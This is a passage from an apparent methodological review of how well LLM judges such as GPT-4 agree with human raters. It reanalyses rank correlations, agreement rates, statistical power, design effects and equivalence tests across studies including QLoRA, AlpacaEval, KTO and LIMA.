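The paper gives a Spearman correlation of 0.55 and a Kendall's tau of 0.43, but the ranks in the table produce somewhat higher values. The published figures would fit eight systems if the two rankings disagreed on the order of two more pairs, so they may come from an earlier version of the ratings. The next table shows how leaving out one or two systems changes the recalculated values.

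| Systems included | Number | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Without Guanaco 7B | 7 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Without GPT-4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Without either | 6 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People ranked Guanaco 7B third and GPT-4 ranked it last, which accounts for 25 of the 32 points in Σd². Without that model, the two rankings differ only on whether ChatGPT is better than Guanaco 13B. The last row has six systems and one swap between neighbours, the same as AlpacaFarm's result for the six models its researchers trained.

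Guanaco 7B could drop so far in rank because the other systems were close together. The systems that people ranked second to sixth are within 48 points of each other, so the second would be expected to beat the sixth only 57% of the time. If people had rated Guanaco 7B 40 points lower, it would have ranked sixth and the correlation for all eight systems would have been 0.88. Those 40 points are worth less than 6 percentage points of win rate, a difference that could easily be chance with 80 prompts. The 131-point gap between its human and GPT-4 ratings is much harder to explain by chance. People and GPT-4 probably valued something different in its responses, but the ratings cannot show what it was or who was right.

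Leaving out Guanaco 7B helps identify the source of the low correlation, but it does not give a better estimate of GPT-4's reliability, because a benchmark's users do not know in advance which model the judge will misplace. For the developers of Guanaco 7B, GPT-4 predicted human preferences very badly, however well it ranked the other seven models.

### Why the choice of systems matters

A high rank correlation is easy to achieve when systems vary widely in quality. Converted to the Elo scale, AlpacaFarm's human win rates cover about 600 points, more than twice the 267 points in *QLoRA*. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that researchers evaluating search engines can inflate the correlation by adding systems of varying quality, even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) tested this with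 chat models. It calculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose Chatbot Arena ratings differed by less than a chosen limit. In every setting, the judges' rankings matched the human ones less well when the systems' ratings were close.

Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks, is even more sensitive to a single system far from the rest. For the eight pairs of Elo ratings in *QLoRA*, it is 0.87, but it falls to 0.34 without GPT-4. The first figure is higher mostly because people and GPT-4 both rated GPT-4 far above the other systems.

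Part of the *QLoRA* data also gives a much higher correlation when used to rank a different set of systems. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, reused the human verdicts for four of the models and collected new ones for Claude. GPT-4 ranked these five systems in the same order as people did, except that it put GPT-3.5 just above Vicuna-13B, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But on comparisons between those two models, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority only 35% of the time, compared with 64% across all pairs. Choosing at random among a win, a draw and a loss would achieve about 35% too. A developer choosing between Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5 would have learned almost nothing from GPT-4's verdicts, despite the high correlation.

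With so few systems, we can infer little about the kind of errors a judge makes, even from a high correlation. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. Kendall's tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On single comparisons, however, the kappas of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the human votes were only 0.27 and 0.30. These kappas are low partly because the judges could declare draws, while the researchers had removed draws from the human votes. A judge can also rank systems well despite frequent disagreements with humans, if these are random enough to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

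Han and Kim checked whether the disagreements were random by simulating judges that disagreed with people as often as the real ones but did not favour any system. The real judges' correlations, including the 0.17, were all within the range that these simulations produced. The researchers found separate evidence that most of the judges favoured particular companies' models, so this result means that a ranking of nine systems is too short to detect such a bias, not that the disagreements were random.

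### What AlpacaEval found about human agreement

The AlpacaFarm team later turned its evaluation into a public benchmark, *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The first version used GPT-4 with a single prompt. It dropped AlpacaFarm's pool of prompts and added noise, which are useful for imitating people but not for ranking models. To compare possible judges, the team used about 650 of AlpacaFarm's instructions, each with verdicts from four crowd workers. They measured how often each judge agreed with the majority of three workers, and how often the fourth worker did.

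| Judge | Agreement with human majority | Spearman correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm's prompt | 66.4% | 0.85 |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | – |
| GPT-4, Vicuna project's prompt | 65.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.93 |
| Always choose the longer response | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

GPT-4 with the new prompt agreed with the majority more often than a crowd worker did, partly because its verdicts varied less. The 3.5-point lead is not large relative to the standard error of each figure, which is up to about 2 points.

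The rule that always picks the longer response agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, more often than ChatGPT did. Its rate was just as close to the crowd worker's, but below it. The team suggested that this reflected a weakness of its annotators, who seemed to value length and lists over factual accuracy. A judge could therefore reach 65% agreement on these data largely by favoring length and lists too. AlpacaEval 2.0, the later version, corrects its win rates for length.

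Raw agreement also predicted the rankings poorly. The Vicuna project's prompt and the length rule were only 3 points apart in agreement, but the prompt's correlation with the human ranking was 0.98 and the length rule's was 0.27. Choosing the longer response often matches people's choice on a single pair, but its errors all favour systems that write longer responses, so they do not cancel out in the win rates.

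These correlations cover only nine models, so *AlpacaEval* warns that they are "not very reliable". The difference between 0.97 and 0.98 is not meaningful, although 0.27 is clearly worse. The team also used about 18,000 human verdicts on 22 models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between the human win rates and those from GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt. This is the team's strongest evidence of agreement with humans, but the models again ranged from LLaMA 7B to GPT-4, and 13 of them came from AlpacaFarm's own experiments with preference training. All the human verdicts came from the same panel of 16 workers, so including more models did not add a wider range of human preferences.

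## KTO: a human study that found a difference GPT-4 did not

Developers choosing between two training methods need to know which is better, rather than how a judge ranks a dozen systems. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared its new method with DPO. People favoured the new method by a statistically significant margin, while GPT-4 favoured it by a smaller margin that was not significant. The difference between the two margins could easily be chance, so these results don't establish that people and GPT-4 disagree.

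### Two methods and 214 conversations

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, which are cheaper to collect than the pairs of responses DPO needs. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO measures how much more likely the model has become to give a response since training began, and compares this with a reference point based on how far the model has drifted overall. It then makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Responses already far above or below the reference point have little further effect.

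The researchers used each method to train a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For the human study, they sampled 256 multi-turn test prompts, each ending with a user message. Workers at an outside annotation service saw the model's response and a reference response from the dataset, and picked the more appropriate one. The workers skipped questions that required specific expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model. GPT-4 made the same kind of comparison. The table shows how often each model beat the reference, with 90% intervals.

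| | KTO | DPO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4 | 68.7% | 65.9% | – |

The workers had to choose one of the two responses, so their win rates do not depend on how ties are counted. Neither the workers nor GPT-4 compared KTO with DPO directly. The reference responses were not very hard to beat, since GPT-4 preferred the original Mistral 7B's responses to the reference responses 52.5% of the time.

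### Testing the gaps

People preferred KTO's response to the reference in 156 of the 214 comparisons (72.9%) and DPO's in 133 (62.1%). The standard errors of these rates are 3.0 and 3.3 points. If the rates are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(3.0² + 3.3²), or about 4.5 points. The 10.8-point gap is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The two 90% intervals can still overlap slightly, as they do here, because the standard error of a gap is smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

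A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, so the standard error is about 2.2 points for each of GPT-4's two rates and about 3.1 points for the gap between them. The 5.2-point gap therefore has a z-score of 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.1. The human result is significant at the usual 5% threshold, but GPT-4's is not.

To test whether people and GPT-4 differ about the two methods, we have to test the difference between the gaps. It is 5.6 points, with a standard error of √(4.5² + 3.1²), or about 5.5, so z is about 1.0. If people and GPT-4 favoured KTO by the same margin, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in ten. The 95% interval for the difference runs from people's margin for KTO being 5 points smaller than GPT-4's to its being 16 points larger.

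These calculations ignore that both models answered the same prompts and were compared with the same references. A paired test, like the one for the DPO volunteers, would be more suitable but requires the individual verdicts. The published totals imply that such a test would give a z of at least 1.95 for the human gap. The z would exceed 2.4 if the two models tended to win on the same prompts, which is likely because a weak reference is easy for both to beat.

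### Why a significant and a non-significant result can agree

In the standard reference on this common mistake, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), Gelman and Stern warned that a change in significance is often not itself significant. The problem also arises when p-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which they would usually dismiss. The z values are 2.8 and 1.3, a difference of 1.5. If they come from two identical experiments, that difference has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4, so even these results are compatible. The two p-values in the KTO study are closer together than these.

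Ethayarajh and colleagues correctly reported that the difference between the methods was significant when people judged the responses and not when GPT-4 did. However, they suggested that one of their theorems might help explain the larger margin with people. They proved that two reward functions can predict the same choices between responses and still assign different values to them. This happens when the functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because that amount cancels out when someone compares two responses to the same prompt. A method that learns from choices, such as DPO, therefore need not produce the responses that people value most.

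It is not clear how this applies to the human study, because the workers also chose between two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt-specific amount would cancel out there too. More importantly, the evidence for the larger margin is so weak that the margin may not need an explanation.

Testing each method separately can lead to the same mistake. KTO's win rate was 7.7 points higher with human judges than with GPT-4 (z of about 2), while DPO's was only 2.1 points higher (z of about 0.5). These gaps differ by the same 5.6 points as before, which still has a z of 1.0. The results are as consistent with GPT-4 being somewhat harsher than people on both models as they are with GPT-4 underrating only KTO.

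Other results in the paper also suggest that GPT-4 can detect KTO's advantage. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the later GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the Mistral models trained on OpenAssistant with KTO outperformed those trained with DPO at every temperature tested. Another model, trained on a different dataset, had an AlpacaEval win rate of 12.5% with KTO and 7.8% with DPO, a gap of about three standard errors on the benchmark's 805 prompts. GPT-4 also preferred KTO to DPO for Llama models that had not first gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the difference was significant for the models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. These experiments used other prompts or models, so they cannot show how GPT-4's results would have changed with more of the OpenAssistant conversations. But the 5.2-point gap in GPT-4's main comparison is mild evidence for KTO.

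### Which prompts GPT-4 judged

People and GPT-4 probably did not judge the same set of prompts. The paper does not give the number behind GPT-4's win rates, but we can estimate it from the intervals. For a win rate p and a 90% margin m, the usual formula gives

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p)/m².

This comes to about 470 prompts for each model. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the published human intervals are about 5% wider than the same formula gives for 214 comparisons. If the researchers calculated GPT-4's intervals the same way, it judged responses to about 520 prompts. The example commands in ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code that accompanies the research, generate 512 responses and have GPT-4 compare up to 512 of them with human-chosen ones, so the number was probably 512. That would leave the z for GPT-4's gap at 1.7.

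Ethayarajh and colleagues called GPT-4's evaluation "the same experiment" but did not say whether it also left out coding and other specialist questions. The intervals suggest that it included them. The workers skipped 42 of 256 prompts, or 16%. If GPT-4 had started with 512 prompts and skipped the same share, about 430 would have remained, and the margins would have been at least 3.8 and 3.9 points instead of the published 3.6 and 3.7. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that GPT-4 started with 512 prompts.

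Suppose GPT-4 did judge the specialist questions, that they made up 16% of its prompts, and that it gave the same win rates as people on the rest. KTO would then lead by 10.8 points on the rest, and DPO would have to lead by about 23 points on the specialist questions to bring the overall gap down to 5.2. If the two methods did equally well on the specialist questions, the overall gap would be 9 points, so the filter would explain less than 2 of the 5.6 points separating the human and GPT-4 results.

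A 23-point lead for DPO on these questions is implausible given the paper's other tests. In experiments with another base model, KTO scored 30.9% and DPO 30.1% on a set of programming problems. On school maths problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. These tests measure whether an answer is correct, not whether people prefer it to a reference, but neither suggests that DPO has a large advantage on technical questions. The filter is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between people's judgments and GPT-4's.

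Skipping coding questions was sensible because workers who cannot read code might choose the response that merely looks better. But it means the agreement rates apply only to questions that a non-specialist can judge. If GPT-4 also judged the specialist questions, no human in this study checked those verdicts, and they may be more or less accurate than its others.

### Agreement on the individual responses

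The paper cites the human study as validation that GPT-4's judgments match people's. GPT-4 agreed with 68.7% of the human verdicts on KTO, but a judge that always chose KTO's response over the reference would have agreed with 72.9%. On DPO, GPT-4 agreed with 65.9% of the human verdicts, compared with 62.1% for a judge that always chose DPO's response.

Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.27 for KTO and 0.28 for DPO, assuming that GPT-4's win rates were the same on the workers' prompts as on its full set. The slightly higher raw agreement on KTO therefore does not mean that GPT-4 judged KTO's responses better. Both kappas are lower than GPT-4's 0.33 with the concise prompt on the DPO summaries. However, the paper reports no human–human agreement, so we cannot tell whether GPT-4 was a poor judge or whether the workers would have disagreed with each other just as often.

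### What a matched design would have needed

A better test of whether people and GPT-4 differ would use the same prompts and responses for both. The researchers may already have had this data. The two agreement rates correspond to exactly 147 and 141 matches out of 214, which suggests GPT-4 judged every comparison the workers judged. Reporting the win rates from GPT-4's judgments on those 214 prompts would have removed any effect of the filter.

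Each prompt would then have four verdicts, because people and GPT-4 each judged both models. If a verdict is worth 1 when the model beats the reference and 0 when it loses, the quantity to calculate for each prompt is

d = (people's verdict on KTO − people's verdict on DPO) − (GPT-4's verdict on KTO − GPT-4's verdict on DPO).

The average of d is the difference between the two gaps, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of prompts. This standard error already accounts for the shared prompts and references.

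Even with matching, though, 214 prompts would probably have been too few for a convincing answer. The published agreement rates imply that the average of d would have a standard error of about 5.5 points if GPT-4's disagreements with people over KTO were unrelated to those over DPO. That is no smaller than the standard error of the unmatched estimate, which benefits from GPT-4's larger sample. The disagreements are probably related, because an unusual reference response affects both comparisons. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would fall to 4.6 points, but a 5.6-point difference would still have a z of only 1.2.

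The workers and GPT-4 should also be asked the same question. The workers had to choose the more appropriate response, while the researchers described GPT-4's criteria as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Mentioning conciseness could affect the comparison, because in the paper's experiments without supervised fine-tuning, DPO made responses much longer, while KTO kept them at roughly the length that fine-tuning produced. If the Mistral models behaved the same way, a judge that followed the instruction should have favoured KTO more than the workers did, not less. Giving the workers GPT-4's criteria, or giving GPT-4 the workers' question, would have shown whether the wording mattered.

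## How sample size limits what a study can detect

The KTO study's 214 prompts were too few to show whether people and GPT-4 really disagreed about the two training methods. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Such a study will miss a real difference of the chosen size one time in five. When there is no difference, it will wrongly report one about one time in twenty.

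*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates statistical power with an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would find one only about 30% of the time.

### How many comparisons a study needs

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from the value it is tested against. 80% of estimates are no more than 0.842 standard errors below the true value. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be about 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors.

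Telling a 55% win rate from 50% requires a standard error of 5/2.802, or about 1.8 points. Near 50%, the standard error is 0.5/√n, so n has to be about 785. A slightly more exact calculation gives 783. Comparing two agreement rates takes more data, because both are uncertain. To tell 82% from 78%, the two scores in the LIMA study, each group needs

n = 2.802² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.78 × 0.22)/0.04²,

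or about 1,570 comparisons. LIMA's half points for draws reduce the variation. If they were as common as in MT-Bench, about 980 per group would be enough. Zhou and colleagues had 50.

The table compares the six studies with these requirements. It assumes that comparisons are independent and that win rates contain no draws. The second column shows the number of comparisons between one pair of systems.

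| Study | Comparisons behind one win rate | Power if the true rate is 55% | Comparisons behind judge–human and human–human agreement | Gap in agreement detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 783 | 80% | 1,570 and 1,570 | 4 points |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 80 | 14% | 1,343 and 721 | 6 points |
| LIMA | 300 | 41% | 50 and 50 | 18 points |
| DPO, main match-up | 150 | 23% | 272 and 125 | 14 points |
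| AlpacaFarm | 805 | 81% | about 650 and 650 | 7 points |
| QLoRA | 80 | 14% | kappa only | – |
| KTO | 214 | 31% | 214 and none | – |

Only AlpacaFarm had enough comparisons to detect a 55% win rate reliably, and none of the studies could reliably detect a 4-point gap in agreement. MT-Bench came closest because it pools the votes on all 15 pairs of models.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 150 comparisons, a win rate has to exceed 58% to be significant. If the true rate is 55%, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by more than 3 points. Card and colleagues warn that significant findings from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes reverse it. They also advise against calculating power from the difference a study observed, which is why the table uses a fixed 55%. Power calculated that way adds no information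 beyond the p-value. For example, a result exactly at the 5% threshold always appears to have about 50% power.

A study needs fewer pairs to detect a difference between a judge's win rate and people's if both judge the same pairs and usually agree. To detect a 5-point difference with 80% power, the paired test needs about 1,030 pairs if the judge and people disagree on a third of them, as in the main DPO match-up, and about 470 if they disagree on 15%.

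A model judge can produce thousands of verdicts cheaply, but extra verdicts reduce only the chance variation in its win rates, not its bias. If a judge gives one of two equally good systems a 53% win rate, a test on about 2,200 verdicts will find a significant difference 80% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". Researchers can correct for such bias with a smaller set of human labels, but the correction depends on how many labels they have.

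### Power in published human evaluations

Card and colleagues examined human evaluations in papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. They collected 117 comparisons between a new model and the best baseline, from 41 papers in which people rated each output on a scale. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three ratings per item. Many papers omitted details needed to assess their statistical power. The number of ratings per item was missing for 34% of the experiments, and the number of workers for 28%.

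Card and colleagues estimated the power of these designs by simulation. They assumed a difference between two models, generated artificial ratings, ran the significance test, and repeated this many times. Power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction. The simulations have to include differences between items and between raters, because treating all raters as identical can overestimate power. The researchers estimated these differences from several large public datasets.

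With the variation in most of those datasets, three workers and 100 items were enough to detect a difference between models only if it was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 required at least ten ratings for each of the 100 items. These figures apply to ratings and cannot be converted directly into win rates. But the LIMA agreement check, with 50 items, was smaller than the typical design that Card and colleagues considered too small.

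### Judgments that share a prompt, a response or an annotator

The calculations so far treat every judgment as independent, which is rarely true. If a prompt is ambiguous, the judge may disagree with people about several pairs of responses to it. One poor response can lose every comparison it appears in. An annotator who likes long answers will apply that preference to every pair.

The design effect measures how much information is lost when judgments come in groups:

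1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of judgments in each group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar judgments within a group are. Grouping makes no difference if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all judgments in a group are the same, so each group counts as one observation. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Large groups can substantially reduce the effective sample size even when ρ is small. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which studies how models give in to users' false medical claims, used the design effect to plan a human check of its judge. Two people labelled 480 items, 48 from each of ten medical questions. A ρ of just 0.05 would give a design effect of 3.35, making the 480 items equivalent to about 143 independent ones.

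Adding a second rater helps less than doubling the number of items. Averaging two independent ratings would halve the variance. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the two raters' results, so averaging them only reduces the variance to 75% of a single rating's.

The 1,343 first-turn MT-Bench votes are also grouped, with about 17 votes on each of 80 questions. With a ρ of 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 750 independent votes. With a ρ of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 320, and the standard error of the 66% agreement rate would double from 1.3 to 2.6 points. The true ρ is unknown, but anyone with the released votes could estimate the standard error without it by resampling whole questions instead of single votes.

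### Six annotators and twenty prompts

The 2026 study by Casu and colleagues had a similar structure but far fewer prompts. It tested whether diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing it word by word, are good judges. It compared three of them with three conventional models, and all six wrote responses and judged them.

For the human check, the researchers used 20 of their 150 prompts, all from the same source collection. They paired each model's response with those of its two neighbours in the circle, which made 120 pairs. The six annotators were colleagues who did not know what the study was comparing.

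With six pairs per prompt and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The 120 pairs therefore carry about as much information as 60 independent ones, and standard errors are 41% larger than if all 120 were independent. If ρ were 1, the pairs would carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. Casu and colleagues allowed for the shared prompts by resampling whole prompts, but Arawjo warns, based on his simulations, against using resampling to compute intervals for samples smaller than 100. The study has only 20 prompts, so its intervals may not be accurate.

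The researchers dropped the annotator who agreed least with the rest (0.49, against 0.56 among the other five). The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator chose a draw and another preferred one of the responses. The annotators therefore differed mainly over when a small preference should count as a draw, and the researchers did not ask them to explain how they decided this.

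Dropping the sixth annotator raised the human baseline, as removing the person who agrees least with the others always does. Six people form 15 pairs, five of which include the dropped annotator. If the two published figures are averages over pairs of annotators, agreement among all six was (10 × 0.56 + 5 × 0.49)/15, or about 0.54. The increase to 0.56 is small, but the sixth annotator may have been as careful as the others. One of any six annotators is likely to have the lowest agreement, and part of a gap of 0.07 on 120 response pairs from 20 prompts could be chance. The sixth annotator may also have had different but legitimate tastes, in which case the baseline describes agreement among people with similar tastes and is higher than a new group of six could be expected to reach.

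Removing the sixth annotator had a less obvious effect on the judges. Casu and colleagues scored each remaining annotator against the other four, using the same chance-corrected measure they used for the judges. The annotators averaged 0.34, with a range of 0.30 to 0.41, and the best judge scored 0.32. The sixth annotator would probably have extended the human range downwards, putting more judges within it, so the removal made the standard harder for a judge to meet. But it may also have raised the judges' own scores by making the reference more consistent.

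The judges' scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. The gap between the best judge and the average annotator was smaller than one standard error, so the study cannot show whether that judge agrees with people slightly more or less than people agree with each other.

### New prompts and new people

Resampling the 20 prompts estimates how much the results might change if the same five people judged other prompts, but not how much they might change if five other people did the judging. Describing people in general requires a sample of both people and prompts, and more of one does not make up for too few of the other.

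Suppose people differ in how often they prefer a certain system, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the measured win rate for three invented studies in which every comparison uses a new prompt.

| People | Comparisons per person | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 2.5 points |

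Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same five people barely reduces the standard error, which can never fall below 8/√5, or 3.6 points. Spreading the original 500 comparisons over 50 people reduces it much more. The usual formula doesn't account for the number of people, so it would give 2.2 points for both studies with 500 comparisons.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured a similar effect with real ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. They simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other, and calculated how many ratings a test needed to detect the difference. In the toxicity data, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough for seven of the eight measures. When it kept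 the batches together, four of those seven needed 2,500 ratings and three needed 1,000. The cause of the problem is the same for chat preferences, but the increase may not be fivefold because these preferences may vary between people by a different amount.

Research on synthetic speech also suggests that the number of people limits what a study can detect. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), listeners compared pairs of speech systems for Indian languages. The ranking usually took 100 to 200 listeners to stabilise, defined as reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all the data. With 200 listeners, adding sentences beyond a certain point made the scores more precise but did little to stabilise the ranking further.

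Studies differ on whether a fixed budget is better spent on more items or on more ratings of each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

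Whether to add prompts or collect more ratings per prompt probably depends on what the researchers want to measure. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, measures that compare the full spread of opinions on an item often worked best with dozens of ratings per item, while some measures based on the most common rating needed only one. A win rate is an average over prompts, so new prompts are usually more useful than repeated ratings. But calculating human–human agreement requires at least two ratings on some items. The number of annotators is a separate decision, since a study with one rating per item can still use a different person for every few items.

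A study with many annotators can still have too little data on each one. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) recruited 288 annotators, each of whom rated only ten pairs. This is a good design for averaging over people's tastes. But the researchers also wanted to use the test by Calderon and colleagues, which checks separately for each annotator whether a model can replace them. With ten pairs per person, these tests had too little power to be informative, so the researchers reported an average over all annotators instead.

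### Why finding no difference does not establish equivalence

Papers often conclude that a judge is as good as a person because they found no significant difference between the two. A small study will usually find none even if the judge is clearly worse. If GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 10 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, a test with LIMA's 50 examples, and draws as common as in MT-Bench, would detect the difference only about one time in three.

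In an equivalence test, researchers assume there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. They first choose a range within which a difference would be too small to matter, for example 5 points in either direction. They then test separately whether they can rule out that the judge is more than 5 points worse and that it is more than 5 points better, a procedure known as two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, this gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. Too little data makes the interval wide, so a small study fails the test instead of passing by default.

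In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), annotators rated 250 pairs of responses that were meant to be equally good, on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. The average ratings did not differ significantly from 3, but the researchers noted that this was not evidence of equivalence. They therefore ran two one-sided tests for equivalence, with a margin of 0.3 set in advance, and all the ratings passed.

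None of the six studies reported such a test of the judge against people, but the published agreement rates allow a rough estimate of the result for four of them. The table again assumes independent comparisons and treats the two agreement rates as coming from separate samples.

| Study | Judge–human minus human–human agreement | 90% interval | Within 5 points? | Within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
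| MT-Bench, first turn | +3 | −0.6 to 6.6 | no | yes |
| MT-Bench, second turn | −1 | −4.6 to 2.6 | yes | yes |
| LIMA | −4 | −14.4 to 6.4 | no | no |
| DPO, concise prompt | +2 | −6.4 to 10.4 | no | no |
| AlpacaFarm | −1 | −5.3 to 3.3 | no | yes |

The MT-Bench figures include ties. The second turn passes the 5-point test only if the votes are independent. With a design effect of 2, its interval would run from −6.1 to 4.1, which goes beyond the 5-point limit. The first turn fails because GPT-4 may have agreed with people over 5 points more often than people agreed with each other. Few researchers would reject a judge for that.

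A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by checking only whether the judge is worse by more than a set margin. With a 5-point margin, the first-turn votes would pass even if the design effect were 4. LIMA and the DPO study would still fail. AlpacaFarm would narrowly fail, but a matched analysis might narrow its interval enough to pass, since the judge and the fourth worker were compared with the same majority verdicts. These calculations were all made after the results were known, whereas a proper test would have fixed the margin beforehand.

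Showing that two agreement rates are within 5 points of each other takes a large sample. If both rates are truly 80%, a study needs about 1,100 independent comparisons per group for 80% power. If the judge's rate is actually 2 points lower, the study needs about 2,200 per group.

Casu and colleagues ran an equivalence test, but it compared the two kinds of judges with each other, not with people. The 90% interval for the difference in their average scores ran from −0.037 to +0.037, within the margin of 0.05. That margin is fairly wide, because the best and worst of the six judges were only 0.10 apart.

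Some researchers derive the margin from the annotators themselves. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin to a fraction of the natural variation in agreement between groups of people. The test by Omar and colleagues repeatedly replaces one of the human verdicts on each item with the model's and measures how agreement changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. The panel of five had an alpha of 0.47, so its disagreement was 0.53, and the test would allow alpha to fall by about 0.05.

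Such a margin is realistic for subjective tasks, where even a good annotator often disagrees with others. But it also widens when the annotators are careless or the instructions are unclear, so a poor human study makes it easier for the model to pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test also resamples items without tracking who judged them, so researchers can use it on data without annotator identities. However, a pass based on five people does not show that the model could replace a member of a different panel.

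## What it means to match human–human agreement

A large enough study can establish that a judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. This is fair evidence that the judge could replace one annotator on the panel, as long as researchers score the judge and the annotators against the same target. It is much weaker evidence that the judge's verdicts are right, because annotators who often disagree set a low standard. Even so, papers often treat it as proof that the judge is good enough.

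*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes the argument in its usual form. Its three judges had kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 with the combined labels of five experts. Each figure lies within the range of kappas between pairs of experts, which the researchers gave as a reason to use the judges on the whole benchmark. But the bottom of that range comes from the two experts who agreed least, and the 0.82 only equalled the lowest kappa for any pair. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used the argument to set a pass mark. The average kappa between its annotators was 0.801, and it classed judges close to that average as "human-like", including one with a kappa of 0.753.

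### A worked example

Suppose one response in each pair is better, and each person independently picks it 75% of the time. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of comparisons. A judge that is also right 75% of the time agrees with a person equally often, so it matches human–human agreement even though a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. A judge that is always right agrees with a person only 75% of the time, because the person is wrong in the other 25% of comparisons.

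Researchers often combine several votes into a majority verdict and score the judge against it. If each person is independently right 75% of the time, the majority of three people is right 84.4% of the time, because two correct votes outweigh one mistake. A judge with the same 75% accuracy agrees with this majority in 0.75 × 0.844 + 0.25 × 0.156 = 67.2% of comparisons. Two people agree with each other in only 62.5%, so the judge appears almost 5 points better than a person even though it is equally accurate.

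The table repeats the calculation for less and more accurate people. The last column shows how often a judge has to be right to agree with the majority as often as two people agree with each other.

| Each person is right | Two people agree | Equally accurate judge agrees with majority of three | Error-free judge agrees with one person | Accuracy the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 53% | 60% | 57% |
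| 75% | 62.5% | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 84% |

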